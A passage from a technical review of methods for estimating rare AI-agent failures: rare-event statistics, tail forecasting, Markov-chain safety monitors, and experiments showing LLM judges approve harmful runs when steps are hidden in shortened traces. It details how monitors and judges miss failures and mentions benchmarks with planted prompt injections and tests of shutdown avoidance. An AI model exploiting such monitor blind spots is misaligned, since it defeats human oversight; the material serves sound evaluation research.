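| 1 run in 2,000 | 5,990 | 19,971 |

The number of runs needed grows tenfold if the failure is ten times rarer or if the judge catches a tenth as many cases, and a hundredfold if both are true. If the grouping removes every trace of the failure, the judge's catch rate $d$ is zero and no number of runs is enough. The upper bound from the rule of three must also be divided by $d$. If a judge that catches 30% of cases flags none of 300 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.3%, not 1%.

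The 30% is an assumption (measured accuracies vary a lot between judges and tasks), and a single average can mislead. The same average could describe a judge that has a 30% chance of noticing any given failure, or one that always notices deleted files, which make up 30% of the failures in the test set, and never notices empty backups. In the first case, reading each run three times raises the catch rate to 66% if the judge's errors are independent. In the second, rereading doesn't help, and the table's last column is far too optimistic for empty backups.

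### Most flags for a rare failure are false

A judge also flags harmless runs. If it flags 1% of them and catches 30% of failures, and one run in 1,000 contains a failure, then in 100,000 runs it flags 30 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 harmless runs. Only 30 of the 1,029 flagged runs, or about 3%, are real failures.

Catching more failures doesn't help much with this. Even if the judge caught all 100, only 9% of its flags would be real failures, because harmless runs are so much more common. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, while still catching 30% of failures, would raise the share to 23%.

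Someone therefore has to check the flags. For the 9,985 runs in the table, the evaluator should expect about 100 false flags and three real ones. If the flagged runs are as long as the average run in Kapoor and Stroebl's logs, they contain almost 12 million tokens in total. A reviewer who checks only their summaries has less to read, but may dismiss a real failure for the same reason the judge would have missed it.

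### Clean records at separate milestones

Evaluators sometimes test a long task in pieces to avoid running it from start to finish. In tests of dangerous capabilities, they may start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and count how often it reaches the next one. In these tests, "success" means the agent did something dangerous, so a clean record means every attempt failed.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be concluded from such a record when the agent can keep trying. In its example, the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, this record is still compatible with a success chance as high as 8.8% at every milestone, which gives a 0.006% chance of four successes in a row. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, these figures imply at most a 1% chance of finishing within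 169 attempts, where an attempt means one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts, because the four successes don't have to be consecutive. The conclusion drawn from the 40 failures therefore depends heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure, which a list of milestones may not record.

Both guarantees assume that the agent's chance at a milestone never exceeds the tested one, whatever happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hidden factor makes every attempt succeed in a fraction $r$ of campaigns and fail in the rest. If two milestones are tested separately from fresh starts, each shows a success rate of $r$, which suggests a chance of $r^2$ of passing both, but the true chance is $r$. With $r$ at 1%, that is one campaign in 100 instead of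 one in 10,000. The state of the backup is also a hidden factor because it affects the risk at every later step of the same run, and testing each step from a fresh state removes the dependence between steps that makes the failure likely.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The rule of three works for a failure that the evaluator can name. For kinds of behaviour that nobody has thought of, there is an estimate that I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes in the Second World War. If $n$ observations include $f_1$ kinds that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly

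$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

We can see why by removing each observation in turn and checking whether its kind still appears among the rest. It is missing only if that kind was seen only once, so a share $f_1/n$ of the observations would have been new. If 300 runs include 12 kinds of behaviour seen only once, about 4% of further runs should show something new.

Böhme applied the idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats kinds of program behaviour as species and test inputs as sightings. The method was meant for fuzzing, in which a machine feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Testers can use the estimate to judge how much is left to discover in a campaign, without knowing how many species exist. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if a campaign has found no error, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, since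 the first error would be a new species.

The estimate of unseen behaviour depends on the labels. The database agent's successful migrations all get the same labels, so 300 of them contain one species and no singletons, and the estimate is zero despite the empty backups.

Merging labels can make coverage look better but never worse. In the example with 12 singletons, if the evaluator merges them into three broader kinds with four runs each, no singletons remain and the estimated unseen share drops from 4% to zero, although the agent hasn't changed. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) states the general rule that merging states can only raise the counts, so the unseen share computed from merged states is a lower bound on the true share. Giving every run its own label is just as uninformative, because every run is then a singleton and the estimate stays at 100% however many runs are added.

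Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to coding agents in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their bound has a 95% probability of holding across all checks together, so developers can check it after every session and use it to decide when to stop testing. An ordinary 95% bound isn't valid for this, because repeated checking gives it many chances to fall too low by luck.

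Li and colleagues tested the procedure on about 5,000 real sessions. A language model described the failures, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 538 kinds. When they resampled from these sessions, they needed an average of 3,045 to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. This was a modest target, since only about 15% of sessions contained any failure. Those roughly 750 failed sessions averaged fewer than one and a half per kind, so most failures were bound to look new. If all failures had been counted as one kind, none after the first would have been new. Li and colleagues acknowledge that very coarse categories may let a valid procedure stop sooner.

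Their experiment also used a weak judge, whose labels agreed with the reference labels 82% of the time. One way of correcting for its errors cut the number of reference labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The reference labels may also miss failures, because the stronger model looked for them only in the 1,033 sessions with an overall success score below 70, and all other sessions counted as free of failures. Rahman and colleagues found irreversible harm in solved runs, so a filter like this could remove the cases that matter most.

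The bound also counts all failures equally, however harmful they are. A one-in-a-million deletion of a production database adds almost nothing to the unseen share. Li and colleagues note that sampling alone cannot limit the expected harm if the harm of a single event is unbounded.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Extrapolation can avoid the need for such large samples if the test records more than pass or fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that prompt. A prompt that triggers the behaviour once in 10,000 tries and one that triggers it once in a billion both look safe after a single try. Recording both as "no failure" discards the difference in probability that the forecast needs.

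Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues converted each probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assumed that, among the highest scores, the share $S(\psi)$ of prompts scoring above $\psi$ follows

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it. They chose a line because, in extreme value theory, the largest values from many different distributions follow the Gumbel distribution, whose tail has this form. On the line, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. If the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000, the factor is two thirds. The line then predicts 0.2% for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

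For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

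The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method usually works well, but some forecasts are too far off to be useful, and the developer doesn't know in advance which ones.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would produce the term in more than half of its tries. Another test used 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions on whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. On questions where no test prompt had made the model favour the harmful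 answer, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, against 0.18 for the simpler method. Choosing between two answers is very different from acting over a hundred steps, and Jones and colleagues caution that the results might not carry over to open-ended prompts.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a later paper on agents, states two assumptions behind the method. The tail must stay close to a straight line out to the scale of deployment, and the test set must include the kinds of task that will score highest there. A rare region breaks the second assumption. If one task in 10,000 involves a failing disk, a test set of 900 tasks has only a 9% chance of containing one, while a deployment of 90,000 tasks should contain about nine. A line fitted without any such task describes only the ordinary ones and may forecast far too little risk. On natural prompts,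 the paper found that the highest deployment scores were above the fitted line, meaning the line underestimated them.

The compute needed is another obstacle for long runs. The smaller test with whole answers needed at least a million answers, 100 for each of 10,000 prompts. A million agent runs at 115,000 tokens each would use 115 billion tokens.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by making the failure artificially common and then correcting for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate the risk of each prompt, then extrapolates to unseen prompts. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's weights so that it produces the event more often, and weight each sample by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. For events with probabilities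 between one in 10 million and one in a billion, such as the presence of particular tokens, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the outputs were short texts. Importance splitting, which restarts runs from intermediate points that seem more likely to lead to the failure, is another option for agents. Both methods require someone to first write a test that detects the failure in a finished run.

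## Markov models fitted to agent traces

Fitting a Markov chain to recorded runs is another way to estimate the probability of a failure that appears in too few runs to measure directly. Every step of every run adds to the transition counts, and multiplying the resulting transition probabilities along a path estimates how likely that path is, even if no run has followed it. The estimate is reliable only if the states are well chosen, because a state that mixes different cases can violate lumpability, the condition under which merged states still form a Markov chain.

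### States from yes/no questions

*ProbGuard* uses such a chain to interrupt an agent before something dangerous happens. An expert first defines the unsafe condition, for example that a household robot has left the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. That condition determines the questions, which here are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up. The software converts each recorded run into a sequence of answers and counts the transitions. In the example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen", so that transition gets a probability of 16.85%.

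During a new run, the monitor looks up the current state and computes the chance that the run never reaches an unsafe state. If this chance is below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. For example, with a threshold of 0.9, the monitor intervenes if the chance is 0.86.

The researchers tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. They fitted each task's chain to 30 runs.

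| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if chance of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents most unsafe runs largely by stopping most runs. The warning is a better compromise because it removes about two thirds of the unsafe runs and keeps 80% of the completed tasks. These results are evidence about common failures, since 40% of the unmonitored runs ended badly and the 30 runs used to fit the chain included many failures.

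A second test used a driving simulator whose controller combines neural networks with handwritten rules. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no alarms on safe drives and warned of each violation between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, though a warning of 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but alarms at that threshold are useless because the monitor also flagged every safe drive.

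If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 30 runs contains none. The fitted model then depends on how the software treats transitions it has never observed. The driving models use plain frequencies, so an unobserved transition gets a probability of zero. The household models add one imaginary observation to every transition the expert considers possible and assign zero probability to those the expert has ruled out. The published algorithm also builds its list of states from the recorded runs, so an unsafe state that never occurred in them may be missing from the chain.

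*ProbGuard* calculates how many runs a statistical guarantee would need. Being 95% confident that the predicted chance of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models and 530 to about 100,000 for the household models. The researchers say they deliberately used only 30 runs, to test whether the monitor is useful and not to certify it. Even a certified model would help little with a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, because the permitted error of 0.1 is ten times that rate.

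The guarantee also doesn't cover errors caused by the choice of questions, as the researchers acknowledge, and more runs don't correct those errors. (TriCEGAR, a related system, learns its questions from the logs with decision trees.) Because the questions come from the safety rule, the chain has no state for a harm that the rule doesn't mention.

### States from clusters of steps

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a method that fits a Markov chain to agent traces without needing a safety rule. It describes each step by a few features, such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry and any error code, and then groups similar steps into clusters. These clusters are the chain's states, along with two final states for success and failure. The chain is meant to estimate things that a pass rate doesn't measure, such as how many runs would succeed if the agent had a larger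 step limit.

Let $Q$ be the table of probabilities of moving between clusters, and $R_+$ the list of each cluster's chance of moving straight to success. A run that starts in cluster $s_0$ succeeds within $d$ steps with probability

$$R(d) = \sum_{t=0}^{d-1} \left(Q^t R_+\right)_{s_0}.$$

Each term is the chance that the run makes $t$ moves among the clusters and then succeeds. The sum, plotted against $d$, is a success curve that rises towards the share of runs that eventually succeed.

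The clustering can remove a rare kind of step before anyone counts a transition. TraceToChain uses Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the squared distances within clusters. For clusters of $a$ and $b$ steps whose centres are a distance $D$ apart, the merge adds

$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,D^2.$$

Merging two clusters of 500 steps each therefore adds $250D^2$, while merging two unusual steps into a cluster of 500 adds just under $2D^2$. The unusual steps would stay separate longer than the two large clusters only if they were about 11 times as far from their nearest neighbour as the large clusters are from each other. The software then chooses the number of clusters using a score averaged over all steps, so two steps out of thousands barely affect the choice.

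The main test in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* used seven sets of 400 artificial runs, with each set imitating a different agent design. The researchers fitted a Markov chain to half of each set and compared the chain's success curve with that of the other half. The largest gap between the curves ranged from 0.018 to 0.053 across the seven sets, with a median of 0.048.

That is a good fit, but the artificial runs came from Markov chains with some noise added to the features. The test therefore shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists. The researchers left the question of whether real agents behave enough like a chain for future work, because raw benchmark runs first need stable definitions of step features.

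### Failure rates that come from smoothing

TraceToChain avoids zero probabilities by adding one imaginary observation to every possible transition. If $c_i$ is the number of visits to cluster $i$ and $c_{ij}$ the number of moves from there to $j$, a chain with $m$ clusters uses

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{c_i + m + 2}.$$

The 2 in the denominator is for the two final states. With six clusters, a cluster with 50 visits and no failures gets a failure estimate of $1/(50+6+2) = 1/58$, or 1.7%. This estimate comes entirely from the smoothing. It would be the same if failure were impossible there or if 1% of visits failed but none of the 50 did, which has a 60% chance of happening.

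These small additions build up along a run. If a run makes ten visits to clusters like this one and has no other way to end, the chain gives it a $1-(57/58)^{10}$ chance of failing during those visits, or about 16%, although no recorded run failed at any of these clusters. With 5,000 visits to the cluster instead of 50, the estimate falls to 0.02% per visit, so the problem mostly affects clusters that agents seldom reach, which are also where an evaluator would look for rare failures.

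TraceToChain reports how uncertain its estimates are. For the cluster with 50 clean visits, its formula gives a 95% interval from 0.04% to 6.3%, wide enough for a careful reader to see that the estimate is uncertain. One of the published models has a similarly sparse "wait" cluster, with an estimated 5.7% chance of moving straight to success and an interval from 0.7% to 15.3%. The point estimate is misleading only if someone uses it without the interval, for example to rank states by risk.

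### Fit tests that a rare failure passes

TraceToChain requires a fitted chain to pass two tests before it is used. The first, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how long successful runs took with how long the chain predicts. The second checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone, using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs a model's accuracy against its number of parameters.

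The Akaike test is needed in addition to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In a controlled check on 15 sets of runs in which each state depended on the previous two, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of the fitted chains, while the Akaike test rejected all of them. Both tests accepted the chains fitted to all 30 sets of runs generated by a first-order chain.

Both can miss a rare failure. A failure that affects 1% of runs can change the success curve by at most 0.01 at any step, because the other 99% of runs are unchanged. The median error on held-out runs was nearly five times as large, so a chain that leaves out the failure could match the data as well as one that includes it.

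The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is even less sensitive because it uses only the lengths of successful runs, so it can't distinguish a run that did harm before succeeding from a harmless run of the same length. Even if all 200 held-out runs had succeeded, the test would reject, by the usual formula, only if the two distributions differed by at least about 0.097 at some point.

The Akaike test selects a longer memory only if the evidence for it is strong. With five clusters and two final states, a chain that uses the last state has $5 \times 6 = 30$ free probabilities, and one that uses the last two has $25 \times 6 = 150$. The longer memory must therefore improve the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the data, by more than 120. If the longer chain predicts an event with certainty and the shorter chain gave it a 1% chance, each occurrence adds $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, so roughly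 26 such events would be needed. A failure in 1% of 200 runs appears in two runs, and each would have to contain about 13 of these events.

Comparing repeated attempts at the same task is more promising. If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability $R$, all $k$ attempts at a task would succeed with probability $R^k$. The researchers suggest treating a higher observed share of tasks with $k$ successes as a sign that the attempts have some hidden condition in common. Suppose 1% of tasks involve a broken disk that makes every attempt fail, and all other attempts succeed. The pass rate is 99%, so if attempts were independent, $0.99^5$, or 95.1%, of tasks would succeed five times in a row. The actual share is 99%, which is higher by 3.9 percentage points, or about four times the failure rate.

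The comparison can't identify the cause of a gap, because ordinary differences in task difficulty produce the same kind of gap. It also depends on the scorer, because runs with an empty backup leave no gap if the scorer counts them as successes.

### Labels from a language model

*ATLAS* uses a language model to label the steps of agent runs. The agent tries to gain administrator rights on 12 deliberately vulnerable practice machines, with 20 runs on each machine and at most 20 steps per run. The language model first reads the runs on a machine and proposes categories for the agent's actions and the machine's responses. It then merges categories that mean the same thing, and finally gives each step one label for the action and one for the response. The last label of each run also records whether the run succeeded.

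An algorithm called Alergia turns the labelled runs into a chain. It arranges them in a tree, where runs share a branch until their labels differ. It then merges points in the tree that have similar continuations and converts the number of runs taking each branch into probabilities. A label can therefore have several states, depending on what came before it. For the database agent, "backup done" after a disk warning could remain separate from "backup done" without one, which is impossible if every label is a single state.

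Alergia starts from a tree in which runs with identical labels so far share a node. If the backup fails silently and no earlier label differs, Alergia cannot separate the failed run from a successful one.

The fitted Markov chains contain useful information. On one machine, the agent exploited a weakness immediately after finding it in only 30% of cases, and otherwise kept exploring. When the researchers used the chains to suggest the next action to weaker language models, successes in 60 runs rose from 1 to 23 for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 3 to 17 for an 8-billion-parameter model. These results show that the chains capture how the agent succeeds, but the experiments didn't test whether they predict failures.

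Twenty runs are very few for that purpose. On the machine just described, every path in the learned model led to success, but 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Another machine's model had 57 states, and its 20 runs of up to 20 steps each gave at most 400 steps in total, so the states averaged at most about seven visits each.

The full models are hard to read, so ATLAS also produces condensed versions, which lose more information. One method keeps only the most likely transitions out of each state, deletes states from which the run can't reach success, and merges groups of states that lead back to each other. It reduced one model from 41 states to 7. The first step removes rare transitions by design, and the second removes dead ends, where many failures would be. An analyst could look for paths to failure instead of success, but the first step would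 still delete an unlikely path. The researchers note that merging may hide important steps, and in their example it hid a step that was important for success.

### How many visits it takes to keep two states apart

Alergia decides whether two states have similar futures with a statistical test based on Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose an event followed $f_1$ of the $n_1$ visits to one state and $f_2$ of the $n_2$ visits to another. The original algorithm keeps the states apart if

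$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1} - \frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ controls how readily it does so. It repeats the test for the states that follow, where the counts are usually smaller. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the square root of the logarithm term is about 1.36, and 20 visits to each state give a limit of $1.36 \times 2/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.61. A state that leads to failure 60% of the time can therefore merge with one that never does.

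| Visits to each state | Largest difference that still allows a merge |
|---|---|
| 7 | any difference |
| 20 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 74,000 | 0.01 |

Alergia's test needs about 74,000 visits to each state to distinguish a 1% failure rate from zero. With seven visits to each, two states' rates would have to differ by more than 1, which is impossible, so the test can't distinguish any two states. The 57 states in the ATLAS model probably stayed separate mainly because their labels differ, since this version of Alergia merges only states with the same label.

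*ATLAS* doesn't state which $\alpha$ it used. It ran Alergia through the AALpy software library, and implementations differ. Another library, jajapy, gives a default of 0.1 in its *Alergia (for MC)* documentation. That value lowers the limit at 20 visits to 0.55 and the visits needed to detect a 1% difference to about 60,000. Even an unusually high value of 0.5 would let states with 20 visits merge at a difference of 0.37, so the missing setting matters little here.

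The test needs so much data because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any underlying rate, including 50%, where random variation is largest. An exact test for rare events would distinguish six failures from none at the usual 5% level, and a state with a 1% failure rate should produce six failures in about 600 visits. A different merge test could therefore reduce the data needed by a factor of more than 100. However, 600 visits per state are still far more than 20 runs provide.

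The original test is much better at keeping a rare branch separate when its outcome is very different. Suppose a disk warning precedes every empty backup, and the next label after such a backup is always "data lost". In 300 runs, three should reach this branch, which is enough to distinguish it from a branch that never loses data. If the data were lost only some of the time, the two branches could be merged. With ten visits in 1,000 runs, this can happen at a loss rate of up to 47%.

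### States that are enough to finish a task

Agents can also work from a coarse state themselves, which keeps their input short on long tasks. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced the growing history with a small state that a program updates after each step:

$$s_t = \phi(s_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}).$$

Here $o_t$ is the new observation and $a_{t-1}$ is the agent's last action. After each update, the program discards the raw text. A language model proposes and revises candidate programs. A program qualifies if the agent using it keeps at least 90% of its full-history success rate and reads less text than it does with a simple starting program.

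The researchers learned one program for each of ten families of simulated household and science tasks. On 254 new tasks, averaged over three evaluations, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the compact states and 80.2% with the full history. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +5.3 percentage points. The programs cut the agent's input by up to 71% on the household tasks and 57% on the science tasks, and by 95% on a longer navigation task. An agent that received only its most recent steps, at about the same length, succeeded 71.9% of the time, so the programs do select useful information. (In two of the families, the program simply kept the last 40 steps.)

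Most of the fields in these states help the agent do the task. When Chittepu and colleagues hid one group of fields at a time from the agent, its success rate fell for seven of the eight groups. In one family, hiding the record of which objects were already clean lowered success from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps.

A safety check may need information that such a program deletes. The program for heating an object and putting it somewhere deletes the hot and cold properties of every object that isn't the kind the task asks for. If the agent heated the wrong object first and left it on a table, the state would not show that the object is hot. The program for cleaning tasks trims its list of searched places once the task is done, so a reviewer couldn't use the final state to check whether the agent had opened a cupboard it was told to leave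 alone. The search was designed only to preserve task success, which neither deletion affects.

The agent's behaviour may change as well. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the success rate can't fall by more than $B$, the sum over all steps of how much the agent's action probabilities differ between the compact state and the full history. Their proof uses success only as a yes/no outcome at the end of the run, so it also applies to whether the run did harm. If $B$ is small, the harm rate can't change much either. A similar success rate doesn't guarantee a similar harm rate, because the agent might finish as many tasks in more harmful ways.

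They chose to preserve success because many tasks have several good solutions and because matching behaviour is difficult with a model they can only query. Both reasons are sensible for saving text, but the study did not measure harmful outcomes. Matching behaviour, the stronger requirement, would also be hard to achieve. $B$ guarantees that the harm rate changes by at most one percentage point over 40 steps only if the action probabilities differ by no more than 0.00025 per step on average.

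A state that reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly may still lack information a judge needs. If the database agent never looks at the size of the backup file, a program could drop the size from the state without changing any of the agent's actions. Chittepu and colleagues warn that a state learned for one language model may omit information that another uses. When they tested a second model on the household tasks, the loss was only 1.5 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. That model was trying to complete the same tasks, however, whereas a safety judge answers a different question.

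Learned programs have two advantages over labels from a language model. Anyone can read them, and they always give the same state for the same run. The heating program has 428 lines and 18 fields, and a reviewer can search it for deletions in an afternoon.

Developers could also make the search reject programs that exceed a limit on harm, but each candidate program for the household tasks ran only once on each of 12 training tasks. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has an 11% chance of appearing in 12 runs, so most candidates that cause it would pass. A handwritten rule that the program must never discard a change to any object doesn't depend on the failure appearing during the search.

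## Experiments that change only what the judge sees

Researchers can test whether a shortened version of a run omits something a judge needs by giving the same judge the full and shortened versions of one finished run and comparing the verdicts. The agent did the same things in both, so if the verdicts differ, either the missing evidence mattered or the judge is inconsistent.

### One run in several versions

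Sheshanarayana and Goli built such an experiment from four existing benchmarks. In AgentProcessBench (250 runs), the judge assesses whether one particular step was right, and in ATBench (758 runs), whether a run was safe. In AgentDojo (754 runs), the judge assesses whether the agent did what the user wanted without obeying instructions that an attacker had planted in a web page or tool output. In PlanRewardBench (441 pairs), the judge picks the better of two runs.

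The native view of a run is the benchmark's original record, and a program makes three abstracted views from it. For the macro-action view, the program replaces an unbroken stretch of at least two tool calls and their results with a marker. For the delegation view, the stretch can be as short as one call, and the marker presents it as another agent's work, although no other agent took part. For the compaction view, the program replaces an earlier part of the run and keeps the recent steps, including the last tool call and its result. Each abstracted view also has a restored version, in which the original steps are put back.

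For example, in the database agent's macro-action view, the judge might read the request, a marker in place of the backup and migration commands, and the agent's final message. The program selects what to hide without access to the correct verdict, and nobody reruns the agent.

The judge works in one of four ways. In direct judging, it reads the view and returns a verdict. In evidence-grounded judging, it first decides whether the visible evidence is sufficient, and abstains if it isn't. In provenance-seeking judging, it may ask for the original steps behind one marker. In deliberative judging, the same model audits its evidence-grounded verdict in a second call, without new evidence. Seven models from Google, OpenAI and Meta served as judges.

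### How many judgments fail

Let $n_i$, $a_i$ and $r_i$ equal 1 if the judge gives a correct verdict on the native, abstracted and restored view of run $i$, and 0 if its verdict is wrong or missing. Sheshanarayana and Goli measure

$$\text{failure} = \frac{\sum n_i(1-a_i)}{\sum n_i}, \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{\sum n_i(1-a_i)\,r_i}{\sum n_i(1-a_i)}, \qquad \text{degradation} = \frac{\sum n_i a_i(1-r_i)}{\sum n_i a_i}.$$

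Failure is the share of correct native judgments that become wrong after the shortening. Recovery is the share of those failures that become correct again when the steps are restored. Degradation is the share of judgments still correct after the shortening that become wrong when the steps are restored.

| Abstracted view | Failure | Recovery | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-action | 31.0% | 87.9% | 5.3% |
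| Delegation | 30.9% | 86.9% | 5.4% |
| Compaction | 20.3% | 79.8% | 4.9% |

Across all three views, restoring the steps recovered 85.5% of the failures and spoiled 5.2% of the surviving judgments. Macro-actions and delegation have almost the same failure rate, as expected, since both views replace a stretch of tool calls with a marker. Compaction may do less damage because it leaves the latest steps visible.

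A restored view contains everything in the native view, so a perfectly consistent judge would recover every failure and spoil no correct judgments. The actual judges still got some verdicts wrong that they had gotten right in the native view. For macro-actions, the unrecovered failures ($31.0\% \times 12.1\%$) and the spoiled judgments ($69.0\% \times 5.3\%$) add up to about 7% of all correct native judgments. For compaction the total is 8%. These totals are a rough estimate of how many verdicts change only because the record is laid out differently. Subtracting them from the failure rates leaves about 24 percentage points for macro-actions and 12 for compaction, so missing evidence still seems to be the main cause of failure.

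Inconsistency is a concern here because many of the judges were weak. Accuracy was measured by taking the share of correct verdicts for each possible answer and averaging those shares, so a judge that always called a run safe would score 50% on a safe-or-unsafe question. With evidence-grounded judging, the seven models scored between 55% and 65% on ATBench. Some of their correct native verdicts were probably guesses, which a small change in the text could easily reverse.

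### Wrong verdicts and abstentions

The four ways of judging differ enormously in whether their failures are wrong verdicts or missing ones. For the macro-action view, as shares of correct native judgments, the figures are:

| Way of judging | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Evidence-grounded | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Provenance-seeking | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Deliberative | 9.4% | 39.9% |

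I would not rank the judging methods by total failures, although direct judging has the fewest and deliberative judging has far more. Those totals include abstentions, and abstaining is the right response when the deciding steps are hidden behind a marker. An abstention can send the reviewer back to the original record, whereas a wrong approval usually ends the review. On AgentDojo's macro-action views, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.4% of its correct judgments with direct judging and 95.2% with evidence-grounded judging. Restoring the steps recovered 99.4% of the judgments lost with evidence-grounded judging, so most of those failures were probably abstentions.

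But abstentions also take time to review. At a 24% abstention rate, someone would have to open 240 of every 1,000 correctly judged runs to avoid about 50 wrong verdicts. The comparison is imperfect because each way of judging starts from a different set of correct native judgments.

Letting the judge fetch hidden steps didn't reduce wrong verdicts. The judge requested them in 43.3% of macro-action cases and decided the rest from the shortened record, so the option is useful only if the judge detects that it needs more evidence. Having the judge deliberate in a second call without new evidence was worse. Across the abstracted views, the second call corrected 8.7% of wrong or missing verdicts and spoiled 28.5% of correct ones.

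### Missing evidence favours approval

For rare failures, the direction of the errors matters more than the total. Sheshanarayana and Goli measured it on ATBench and AgentDojo, where each verdict either accepts or rejects a run. Direct judges approved 41.3% of the bad runs that they had correctly rejected when they saw the full record, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs that they had correctly approved. This is probably because a judge rejects a run for something specific it sees, and the rest of the run looks fine if the marker covers that step.

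Suppose a direct judge sees the full records of 1,000 runs, 10 of them harmful, and judges every run correctly. At these rates, it would approve about four harmful runs and reject about 65 harmless ones if it saw the shortened records instead. Its overall failure rate would be only 7%, but it would miss 41% of the harmful runs. An evaluator can therefore learn very little about rare failures from an overall failure rate.

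Evidence-grounded judges approved fewer of the bad runs they had previously rejected (29.4%), and deliberative judges approved fewer still (24.8%). These rates don't predict how often judges would miss rare harm in practice, because the bad runs came from benchmarks that contain many of them, and the program hid steps regardless of where the harm occurred. Judges might miss a harmful event nearly every time if it takes up one step inside a hidden stretch, but might never miss one that the agent mentions in its final message.

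### Why the judge has to be asked again

The 85.5% recovery rate does not by itself show that missing evidence caused the failures, because a judge that ignored the evidence could also produce a high rate. If a judge decided every verdict by coin toss, half of its correct native judgments would become wrong on the abstracted view, and half of those would become right again on the restored view. The sample contains only judgments that were right on the native view and wrong on the abstracted view, so some will become right again by chance.

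Sheshanarayana and Goli checked for this with two judge models on two benchmarks. They reran the judge on the failures with the same shortened view. They also tried a partial restoration, which showed the judge the order and names of the actions and tools but left out arguments, results and text. The table gives the share of failures that recovered in each case.

| Benchmark and judge | Asked again | Partial restoration | Exact restoration |
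|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.5% | 42.8% | 80.0% |
| AgentProcessBench, GPT-OSS 120B | 24.6% | 34.0% | 82.5% |
| ATBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.1% | 53.9% | 81.9% |
| ATBench, GPT-OSS 120B | 30.2% | 47.2% | 73.6% |

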